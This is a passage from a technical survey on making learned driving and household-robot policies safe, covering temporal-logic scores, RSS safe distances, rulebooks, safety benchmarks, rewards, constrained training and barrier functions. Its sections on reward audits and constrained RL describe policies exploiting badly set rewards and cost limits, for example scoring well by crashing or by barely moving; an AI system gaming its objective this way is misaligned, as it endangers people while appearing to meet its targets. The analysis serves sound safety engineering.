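| 0.5 s | +6.0 m | +1 m/s² | 0 s |
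| 0.7 s | +3.2 m | −7 m/s² | −0.2 s |
| 1.0 s | −0.9 m | −7 m/s² | −0.5 s |

The −0.9 m means that the car would overshoot the pedestrian's position by 0.9 m, hitting the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. The program has to calculate this signed gap explicitly, because the physical distance between two bodies is never negative and would give every collision the same score.

The response score is less informative, because a car that has not begun braking after 0.5 s scores −7 whether it brakes at 0.7 s or never. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes this "space" robustness from time robustness, which measures tolerance to events happening earlier or later. The last column of the table shows a time margin, which is more useful for a deadline.

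If a specification joins the outcome and the response with "and", the program takes the lower of their scores, +6.0 m and +1 m/s², but comparing a distance with an acceleration is meaningless. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* first divides each quantity by a typical value, but the values chosen then determine which requirement dominates the score. Taking the minimum also discards everything except the worst moment, so a car that passes ten pedestrians at 30 cm scores the same as a car that passes one at that distance. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several functions that replace the ordinary minimum and maximum.

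A drive on which no pedestrian appears satisfies the response specification automatically. Test reports should therefore state how often the triggering condition occurred, so that readers don't mistake a drive without pedestrians for evidence of good braking. Engineers use the score for grading and also to guide searches for failures in simulation.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A gap of zero in the outcome specification means a collision, so to avoid one, a car needs a larger distance as its working limit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives such a distance for following another car. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

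The derivation assumes the worst behaviour that the model allows. The car ahead, at speed v_f, brakes at its maximum b_max and covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The car behind, at speed v_r, needs a response time ρ and may even be accelerating at a during it. It covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² in that time and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Then it brakes at b_min, the least braking the model demands of it, and covers another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). The initial distance has to make up the difference between the two cars:

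d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing only the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is always the slower one, so the distance keeps shrinking until both have stopped. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, the distance could be smallest partway through and the formula could understate what is needed.

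Two cars are travelling at 50 km/h when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 6 m/s². The safe distance between them is 6.9 + 0.3 + 18.5 − 12.1 = 13.6 m, or about one second of travel.

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.6 m |
| Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 16.0 m |
| Own braking is 5 m/s² | 17.3 m |
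| Response time is 1.0 s | 23.9 m |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 25.7 m |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance falls below d_min, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at a rate of at most a during the response time, and after that it must brake at a rate of at least b_min until the distance is safe again. In STL, with H meaning "throughout the past interval", the braking requirement for a moving car is G (H[0, ρ] distance < d_min → deceleration ≥ b_min).

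The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions considers each dangerous episode in turn. Each episode begins exactly at the safe distance, which is defined so that the proper response is enough to prevent a collision, and ends with a safe distance or a standstill. When several cars are nearby, the controller computes a limit for each and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a safe sideways distance, right-of-way rules and a duty to avoid an accident if the car can do so without causing another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model, proving safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on.

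### Assumed parameters and blame

The guarantee holds only if the assumed numbers are right. A following distance of 13.6 m is 2.4 m too short if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and the following car has no way to measure the other car's braking limit. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) likewise states that the distances follow from simple physics if response times and the limits on acceleration and braking are known.

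Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and treat it as a trade-off. A very high b_max would cover nearly every real car, but the controller would then treat moving traffic as if it stood still, and normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads, to define what drivers may reasonably assume about each other. Real traffic could still exceed those values, so someone has to measure how often it does.

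A deeper objection is that RSS is meant to guarantee only that a car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one (*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2020). Under the parameters above, the car needs 25.7 m to stop for a stationary person. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead on a road where cars have priority, the car is not responsible for the collision under the model, even though the pedestrian is hurt.

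Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the stronger guarantee is impossible. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, and it could avoid every such position only by staying parked. They also prove that no collisions would happen if every road user obeyed the rules. Their reply is convincing for traffic between cars but less so for pedestrians, who include small children and suffer nearly all of the injury when an assumption fails.

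Much of what RSS requires depends on who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians do. The model assumes that a person standing there could move about 0.5 m in any direction before stopping, and it requires the car to be able to stay outside that circle. For a child hidden behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption that every hidden spot contains the worst possible road user, because it would make driving too defensive. They rely instead on further "reasonable" assumptions, whose parameters are again open to dispute, in the case where a mistake is most likely to kill. A developer can use RSS to set following distances, but should keep a separate requirement on injuries, regardless of who is to blame.

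### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every requirement. A car must not cross a solid line, but crossing it may be the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), which describes the method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy, handles such conflicts with a rulebook, a finite set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule measures how badly a possible drive violates it. One drive is better than another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-ranked rule less.

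The order need not place every rule above or below every other. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two rules may also be equivalent or incomparable, so neither takes precedence. Incomparable rules can leave two drives unranked, and the developer must then refine the order before the car can choose between them.

Suppose the rules, in order of priority, are "do not hit a person", "do not hit a vehicle", "do not cross a solid line" and "do not brake or steer harshly". With the pedestrian 15 m away, braking in the lane ends in an impact at 29 km/h. A successful swerve breaks only the two lowest rules, so the rulebook selects it. The rulebook still selects the swerve when a lorry is coming the other way, because it ranks people outside the car above vehicles. A head-on crash could kill the car's occupants, so the second rule is badly written and should measure harm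 to the people inside.

The ranking also requires a correct prediction of each outcome. After the 0.5 s delay, the car is 8.1 m from the pedestrian, a distance it covers in 0.58 s at 50 km/h. Accelerating sideways at 8 m/s², it moves about 1.3 m in that time, which is enough only if the pedestrian has just entered the path. Steering uses the grip that the tyres need for braking, so the car hits the pedestrian at nearly full speed if the swerve fails.

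Planners with strict priorities, such as the one in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, first minimise violations of the most important rule and use the other rules only to choose among the plans that remain. If the top rule were "keep as far from pedestrians as possible", the car would cross a lane line to get one centimetre farther away. The rule therefore needs a distance beyond which it counts as satisfied.

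Who should rank the rules remains unsettled. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that combines rulebooks with driving scenarios, groups rules into safety, road compliance, predictability to other road users, and passenger comfort. It offers its rankings only as baselines because predictability, for example, matters more in dense traffic, where a hesitant car can confuse others. It also proposes learning the priorities from data. A learned ranking may suit traffic better, but it brings back the problem that written rules were meant to solve, because someone must check that the car did not learn to rank progress above caution.

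### Pixels and the true state

All of these formulas refer to the system's true state. Manganaris and colleagues define the basic propositions of such logics as functions of that state, so gap > 0 can be evaluated once the positions of the car and the pedestrian are known. The policy receives pixels instead, and nobody can write a formula that identifies a pedestrian from them. A cyclist pushing a bicycle, a wheelchair user and a person half hidden by a van share no pattern of brightness and colour that a rule could list, while a life-size advertisement may look almost exactly like a person. A separate trained detector could identify pedestrians, but it would make its own errors, and agreement between two networks is weak evidence that either is right.

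A program that checks the specification therefore has to get the true state from another source. In a simulator, the software sets the pedestrian's position, so the program can read it directly. On a test track, instruments measure it, and people can label recorded drives afterwards. In ordinary use, the car has only its own estimates. If its detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor has no estimated gap to evaluate and reports no violation.

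Small position errors are easier to handle than missed objects. If the estimated gap is always within 1 m of the true gap, an estimated score of at least +1 m rules out a true violation. In proofs, such a bound is called a perception contract. An estimate that misses a pedestrian entirely violates any such bound, so the contract must exclude that case, and someone must justify the exclusion.

The word "appears" in the response specification is ambiguous. A person 0.5 m wide who walks out from behind a van at 1.5 m/s takes a third of a second to emerge completely. Starting the clock when any part of the person is visible, rather than the whole body, adds that third of a second to the measured delay, and the car travels 4.6 m in that time. Two teams could therefore test the same car against the same formula and disagree about whether it passed. The specification should state what share of the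 body must be visible, and the minimum size in the image, for the clock to start.

### Rules in ordinary language

A household robot faces hazards too varied for developers to write a formula for each one. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a box that is too heavy to lift and a cup of hot coffee that the robot should not hand to a child. If a robot uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), or a language model that directs a VLA, developers can write safety rules in plain words and rely on the model to apply them. A list of these rules is called a robot constitution. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, mentions a process that generates constitutions from data.

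The instruction "Do not hand hot drinks to children" is easy for people to read and correct, but it contains no threshold for a program to check. Whether the robot follows it still depends on the model recognising from pixels that the cup is hot and the person is a child.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of judgement. *Gemini Robotics* scored models on ASIMOV by how often their yes-or-no answers about safety matched human assessments. Version 2.0, from Jindal and colleagues, has 319 written scenarios based on US hospital injury reports, such as a three-year-old with a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must name the most likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would reduce the danger. Its 287 short generated videos test whether the model can recognise a developing accident and identify the last moment when a robot could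 have prevented it. It also includes 164 images with physical limits, such as a maximum weight, for which the model must point to objects the robot may handle.

In September 2025 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly named the type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. They did worse on tasks closer to acting, with top scores of 74% for judging an action's effect and 66% for judging the severity of the injury that could still follow it. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. Models pointed to forbidden objects in 38.6% to 75% of the image tasks. After further training on only 200 examples, a Gemini robotics model had a lower violation rate than all the major models, which suggests that the weakness was partly due to unfamiliarity with such limits.

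In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) reported that the new model was better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks, by 6% on text and 10% on video. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 and a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the benchmark tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses forbidden tasks, triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keeps the VLA from attempting infeasible tasks, and asks for human help when an instruction is unclear. Because it tests decisions with physical consequences, ASIMOV-Agentic is closer to a response specification than a questionnaire is.

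Other groups have also tested models on more than answering questions. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six current language models control of a pair of robot arms and tested them with four unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that rule-following tests and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately assess whether models make safe decisions. Their benchmark includes 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over a longer period.

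### From judgement to motion

A correct judgement can still come too late. In ASIMOV-2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment for intervention within 0.5 s of the human answer in 56% of videos, with an average error of 0.75 s. A car at 50 km/h travels 10.4 m in 0.75 s. Some of that error may come from the human answers, because Jindal and colleagues kept videos on which the raters' times had a standard deviation of up to 1 s. The model also received each full video before answering, whereas a robot has to act before it knows how the scene ends.

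*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports an average error of 0.96 s for the new model on a separate test of finding key moments in video. This is an error in locating an event, not the robot's reaction time. But if a robot did stop 0.96 s late, the gap between a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving towards them at 1 m/s would shrink by 2.5 m, which is more than the 0.89 m separation calculated earlier for that arm.

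The model that makes the judgement may not control the movement. Hansen and Xu describe ER 2 as a high-level planner that hands motor control to a separate VLA. They found that it halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. The person's safety also depends on how quickly the stop command arrives, how far the limbs travel afterwards and how hard they could strike. Testing the planner's decisions measures none of these, but a program can check them with formulas like the earlier ones, such as one requiring the arm's speed to be zero within 0.4 s of a person crossing the separation limit.

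Google DeepMind divides the work similarly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach to safety, in which the model reasons about hazards and separate low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company says the feature that stops work when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models in safety-critical work such as transportation.

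## Putting the safety objective into the training

Training changes a network's weights only in response to a numerical signal, so a safety requirement must be part of that signal to affect the policy. Developers can express the requirement as recordings of safe driving to copy, a reward that falls when something goes wrong, a limit on how often that may happen, or a mathematical condition that every action must satisfy.

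### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, the network proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. Car fleets can record huge numbers of examples, and nobody has to define good driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) add in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that the network can learn offline and therefore safely, while reinforcement learning typically needs millions of trial runs or a faithful simulator.

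Averaging the error over all frames is a weakness because drivers rarely brake hard. In the driving logs that Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used for *RedLight-VLA*, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames, so a network could handle those frames badly and still have a low average error. Sudhakar and colleagues therefore gave up to 15 times the normal weight to frames in which the recorded car was about to brake or pull away. If every hard-braking frame had the maximum weight and all others had a weight of 1, hard braking's share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to about 19%.

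Sudhakar and colleagues also trained the network to output the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. Together, the two changes reduced the path error by about 12% in scenes where the human driver was about to slow down. The share of planned paths that crossed the stop line at a red light fell only from 7.3% to 6.8%, and false stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. They give no uncertainty intervals and tested only in open loop, so the small gain at red lights may not carry over to driving. They also note that reweighting cannot produce a behaviour missing from the logs, which is a serious limit when pedestrians appear at 15 m.

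The usual error measure also doesn't account for which mistakes are dangerous. Suppose the human driver stopped 1 m short of a pedestrian. A plan that stops 2 m before that point and one that stops 2 m past it have the same error, but the second plan hits the pedestrian. *DriveDPO* (2025) identifies this symmetry as a safety risk of imitation in emergency braking.

Training error is measured only in situations the human driver reached, but the policy's own small errors take it into others. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026; CARLA is a driving simulator) concludes that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary for good driving but not sufficient.

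### Causal confusion

A policy can also match human drivers for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second's have the dashboard masked. The first network may learn to brake when the light is on. This gives a low training error, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never starts braking.

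To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained networks on simple control tasks and Atari games, with and without the previous action added to the input. In the games, they showed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But when the networks controlled the task themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely.

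De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far, needed more human interventions, and had 6.5 collisions on average against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

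Codevilla and colleagues found the same kind of confusion in realistic simulated traffic. In recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the network associates low speed with not accelerating, and the car has trouble setting off again. They tried to reduce this "inertia problem" by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which makes it depend less on the speed reading.

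The car in the running example could have the reverse problem. A full stop from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 1.7 s, or 17 frames at ten images a second. The car is already slowing in nearly all of those frames, so the rule "keep braking if the car is slowing" reproduces almost the whole stop. The rule fails at the start, when the pedestrian has just appeared and the car is still at full speed.

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading past speeds from the input, but they also contain useful information. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the task and kept the one that performed best. The search took only tens of trial runs on two simple control tasks, but they did not test it on driving. Other developers fine-tune the policy on edited hazard scenes.

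Such shortcuts persist in current models, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes them as an open challenge. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six released driving policies on images with and without a nearby pedestrian. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within 1 m of where the pedestrian would be. Showing the pedestrian produced genuine avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). The test was open-loop, so some policies might have reacted later. It also does not show whether the policies failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but did not respond.

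*Act on What You See* (2026) examines networks that steer robots among people. It finds evidence that the networks' internal signals distinguish pedestrians from objects and encode the risk of a future collision, but that their actions do not reliably reflect this information. Better perception alone would therefore not fix such a policy.

### Rewards and their exchange rates

In reinforcement learning, the reward reflects the results of the policy's own mistakes, and a simulator can make a pedestrian step out at 15 m thousands of times. Rendering camera images for all those runs takes a lot of computation, so *DriveZero* (2026) first trains a policy that receives privileged information from the simulator instead of images, then uses that policy's drives to teach a camera-only network. Since the camera network learns by imitation, it could still pick up the wrong cues.

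A reward also sets an exchange rate between safety and everything else. Suppose each second saved is worth 1 point and a collision costs 1,000. The car is approaching a parked van that may hide a pedestrian, and it could wait 2 s for a clear view. Waiting costs 2 points, while driving on costs an average of 1,000p, where p is the probability of a collision. Driving on is better whenever

1,000p < 2, or p < 0.2%.

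Maximising this reward therefore means accepting up to one collision in every 500 such encounters. No requirement specifies that rate, which follows from the ratio between two weights that someone may have chosen for convenience.

Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 lowers the threshold to 2 in a million. The policy then has to distinguish between very small risks. By the rule of three, it would take about 1.5 million encounters without a collision to show that the risk is below the threshold. A large penalty can also stop training from making progress, because a policy that still crashes often does best by not moving.

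A fixed penalty per collision fails in another way when the pedestrian appears at 15 m. Braking alone cannot prevent that collision, but full braking lowers the impact speed from 50 km/h to 29 km/h. The penalty is 1,000 points at either speed, so the policy gains nothing by braking. If the penalty grew with the square of the impact speed, full braking would reduce it by two thirds.

Rewards are also awkward for expressing requirements that extend over time, and Manganaris and colleagues attribute the same limitation to demonstrations. A reward based only on current positions and speeds cannot express "brake within 0.5 s of the pedestrian's appearance", so the designer has to add a timer that records how long the pedestrian has been visible.

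### An audit of published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers set these weights. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten in detail and corresponded with their authors about missing information. They then applied eight checks for common design errors. Nine of the ten rewards were specified well enough to calculate a score for a whole trip.

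One check compares the score of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The crashing car scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions. This happens when the points for half a trip exceed the collision penalty.

Another check is to calculate how far a car must drive between crashes for driving to score better than staying parked. If the reward is 10 points per kilometre and the penalty for a crash is 1,000, a successful 10 km trip earns 100 points and a crash halfway costs a net 950. Driving breaks even at 9.5 successful trips per crash, which is 95 km plus the 5 km before the crash. This reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 km.

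None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable. The estimate for the teenager is rough, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and the audit covers rewards from research papers, not those that carmakers use.

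Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designers expected to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Shaping can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes and keeping any shaping terms separate. To keep the policy from learning to stay still, they suggest starting with a better-trained policy, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its true value as the policy improves.

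All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward may suit only the conditions in which the team tested it.

### Limits in place of penalties

Constrained reinforcement learning lets developers set a limit on harm instead of a price for it. The training program records a cost c whenever the policy violates a safety rule, separately from the reward r, and looks for a policy that solves

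maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where E is the average over episodes (complete runs of the task), the sums run over the steps of an episode, and d is the limit. Most versions also give later steps slightly less weight.

The usual method maximises r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the current price of a violation. After each round of training, the program compares the measured average cost C with the limit and updates the price:

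λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight λ changes. Suppose the limit is 1 collision per 1,000 episodes, the policy has 3, λ is 1,000 and η is 50,000. The collision rate is 0.002 above the limit, so λ rises by 50,000 × 0.002 = 100, to 1,100. λ keeps rising while the collision rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

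The limit applies only to the average. A limit of d = 1 is met if every episode has a cost of 1, but also if 99 episodes have no cost and the hundredth has a cost of 100. Because costs are never negative, at most a fraction d/k of episodes can have a cost of k or more, but the limit does not cap the cost of any single episode. *AutoCost* (2023) observes that a limit of exactly zero would solve this, since non-negative costs average zero only if violations never happen. But no finite number of training runs can confirm that the true average is zero.

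Averaging can also hide a rare hazard. If a pedestrian steps out in only 1 of every 10,000 episodes, a policy that hits every one of them averages 0.0001 collisions per episode, well within a limit of 0.001. A better constraint counts collisions only in the episodes where a pedestrian steps out. For a pedestrian at 15 m, where some impact is unavoidable, it should measure how far the impact speed exceeds the lowest achievable speed.

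### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated household robot. They took a model trained by imitation and trained it further to find objects, pick them up and fetch them from other rooms. The scenes included fragile objects, dangerous equipment, narrow corners and items close to falling. Each violation of a safety rule added 1 to the episode's cost.

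The table compares the result with the same kind of further training for task success alone, and with a version that subtracts safety costs directly from the reward.

| Task | Task success only | Costs subtracted from reward | Constrained training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 75.0% success, cost 4.8 | 86.5% success, cost 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% success, cost 7.1 | 91.8% success, cost 7.5 | 92.8% success, cost 0.4 |
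| Fetch it | 60.5% success, cost 43.4 | 45.0% success, cost 18.2 | 63.7% success, cost 8.1 |

Compared with training for task success alone, the constraint reduced total cost by 83.58%, and success rose slightly on every task. The worst episodes also became much less severe, even though the constraint limits only the average cost. The training scenes mattered as much as the method. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple single rooms without the special hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0.

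These are large improvements, but the robot still committed about eight violations in an average fetching task. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost of the model trained only for task success, so it reflects how unsafe that model was, not how much harm is tolerable. For finding an object, the limit was about 2.3. The trained policy met it under normal conditions, but the constraint had applied only to the conditions in training, and the cost rose to 3.2 when the colours, lighting and materials all changed.

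In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested SafeVLA and counted a task as successful only if the robot completed it without any violation. SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation tasks and 34% of fetching tasks. Their own method trains a second network to estimate how close the robot will come to a violation even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Training uses only the task reward when this estimate shows a comfortable margin, and only the safety estimate otherwise. This method raised violation-free success to 68% in navigation and 49% in fetching.

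Keeping the two signals separate seems to help. In a navigation test with another robot, the rate of violation-free success was 54% with separate signals and 33% when the same estimate was used as an ordinary penalty. The estimate is learned from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns to images, so it can be wrong and does not guarantee safety.

A low cost can also mean that the policy barely did anything. In a simulated racing task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), none of 1,000 test episodes completed any of the route's seven stages. Across six training methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, so the lower costs largely reflected less movement.

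Policies also have to make mistakes to learn from costs, and those mistakes are unacceptable around people. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this trial and error into a learned video model that predicts what the camera would see and how likely a collision would be. The constraint then applies to predicted collisions, so collisions the video model fails to predict don't affect training.

### Training with a safety certificate

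A control barrier function makes it possible to restrict every action instead of an average. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore stays safe, provided that an action satisfying the condition is always available.

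For a car approaching a stationary pedestrian, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, v²/(2 × 8 m/s²). If the car brakes at a rate b, then h changes at a rate of −v(1 − b/8), and the condition becomes

b ≥ 8(1 − αh/v).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 50 km/h, the car must brake at a rate of at least 0.5 m/s² when the gap is 25 m, 3.4 m/s² at 20 m and 6.3 m/s² at 15 m. At 12.1 m, where h is zero, it must brake at the full 8 m/s².

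This calculation leaves out the half-second delay, which adds 6.9 m to the stopping distance. With the delay included, h is already −4 m when the pedestrian appears at 15 m, so the guarantee does not apply. To cover this case, engineers need another barrier function that treats the edge of the parked van as a possible pedestrian and makes the car slow down before anyone appears.

*BarrierNet* (2021) builds such conditions into a neural network as a final layer. The earlier layers output an action, and the barrier layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest action that satisfies the conditions. The layer is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the weights would alter the corrected action. The network can therefore train with the layer in place and adjust how early and how strongly the layer intervenes. Engineers can instead filter actions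 during operation, without changing the training.

*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds this layer to a network that turns camera images into acceleration and steering commands. A later version, *ABNet* (2024), combines several barrier layers that can attend to different parts of the image. In closed-loop simulation, cars controlled by ABNet passed every obstacle without a crash.

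The layer's guarantee depends on the state information it receives. The function above requires the gap, the car's speed and its maximum deceleration. For a walking pedestrian, it would also require the pedestrian's speed and direction. If the camera overestimates the gap by 3 m, the car stops 3 m too far forward. Engineers can prevent this by subtracting a known error bound from h, but if the system fails to detect the pedestrian, the layer permits any speed.

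Barrier functions can also make a policy too cautious to be useful. In Tayal and Nambi's household navigation test, a barrier-function method that worked from images had a slightly lower cost than their own method (1.22 against 1.44), but it succeeded without violations only 24% of the time, against 68% for theirs.

### Choosing a method and reviewing it

Most projects will need a combination of these methods. For the car in the running example, a reasonable plan is to learn ordinary driving by imitation, then train in closed-loop simulation with many pedestrians who step out at different distances. The constraint should limit collisions when the car can still stop, and training should penalise impact speed when it cannot. Reward weights are best kept for things people are willing to trade off, such as comfort and travel time. A barrier layer is worth adding if radar or another sensor measures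 the gap reliably, but it is a poor substitute for training when the only estimate of the gap comes from the same camera network.

Reviewers will often have to ask for the details they need to judge these choices. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail fully described its reward, the discount on later rewards, when an episode ended and how long each time step lasted. The table lists the records to request for each method.

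| Method | Records to request |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation | Number of hard-braking frames and pedestrian emergencies in the data; any extra weight they received; every input that reveals past speed or actions; closed-loop results with and without those inputs |
| Reward | Full formula and weights; the collision risk at which driving on scores better than waiting; shaping terms, listed separately; every change to the weights and the reason for it |
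| Constraint | Definition of each cost; the limit and where it came from; how often each hazard occurred in training; costs of individual episodes, including the worst; task completion rate |
| Barrier function | Formula for h; source and error bound of each quantity in it; assumed braking capacity and delay; how often no available action satisfied the condition |

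## Testing whether the policy acts on the hazards it sees

Training records show only what a policy could have learned. To find out how it responds to emergencies, an evaluator has to present it with a hazard and measure whether its action changes, by how much and in which direction. Several research groups did this in 2026 with publicly released driving models and found that most of the models reacted weakly or not at all.

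### Four failures that end in the same collision

When a car hits a pedestrian, the remedy depends on how its policy failed. The policy may not have detected the pedestrian, or it may have detected them without changing its plan. It may also have braked too weakly or too late, or moved the wrong way, for example by swerving towards the pedestrian.

A collision rate cannot distinguish these failures. In the running example, every possible braking response ends in a collision:

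| Response to the pedestrian | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| Full braking after 0.5 s (the best available) | 29 km/h |
| Braking at 4 m/s² after 0.5 s | 41 km/h |
| Full braking after 1.0 s | 48 km/h |
| None | 50 km/h |
| Accelerating at 2 m/s² after 0.5 s | 54 km/h |

A low collision rate can mislead too. When Yang and colleagues tested six policies, collisions depended mainly on how far each policy planned to drive. DiffusionDrive planned half the distance that human drivers covered. At an input speed of 8 m/s, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 9.2% with the pedestrian edited out. SimLingo planned more than twice the human distance, and its rates were 40.5% and 36.6%. Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to either policy's collision rate, although DiffusionDrive's was much lower.

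Average scores have the same weakness. In *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven end-to-end models in 88 scenes with dangerous pedestrian behaviour. The mean driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone which failure caused the drop.

### Counterfactual scene pairs

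A counterfactual scene pair is two inputs that differ in only one object. The evaluator runs the policy on both with the same speed history, route instruction and random seed, so any difference between the two plans must come from the object.

*ReactBench-AD* makes its pairs by adding objects to real recordings. Each scene gets three edited versions, one with a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s, one with a pedestrian standing still and one with a stationary car. The benchmark places the object where the recording car's front bumper was after a look-ahead time of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s, so a car that continues as recorded will hit the object after that time. In the running example, contact would come after 1.1 s.

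The software estimates the road surface from laser measurements, places the object on it, and draws the object into four successive frames and up to four camera views. It hides any part of the object that would be behind something else, adds a shadow, and matches the camera's blur, noise and colour. No other pixels change. The original scenes are 3,228 from NAVSIM, a standard driving benchmark, and 1,045 from a dataset that NVIDIA released. Editing each scene with every combination of three objects and four look-ahead times gives 51,276 edited scenes, in which the car is travelling at 5 to 40 km/h.

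The benchmark scores both plans against the added object, although the policy saw it in only one of the two inputs. The other plan shows what would have happened if the policy had ignored the object. The main measure is

safety gain = share of plans that are safe with the object in view − share that are safe without it in view.

A plan is safe if the car is not at fault in any collision within 4 s and, where the dataset includes maps, stays on the drivable area. The subtraction accounts for plans that avoid the object by luck, for example when a crossing pedestrian would have cleared the path anyway. The benchmark also records the mean speed at contact when both plans end in a collision, and how often the two plans are nearly identical.

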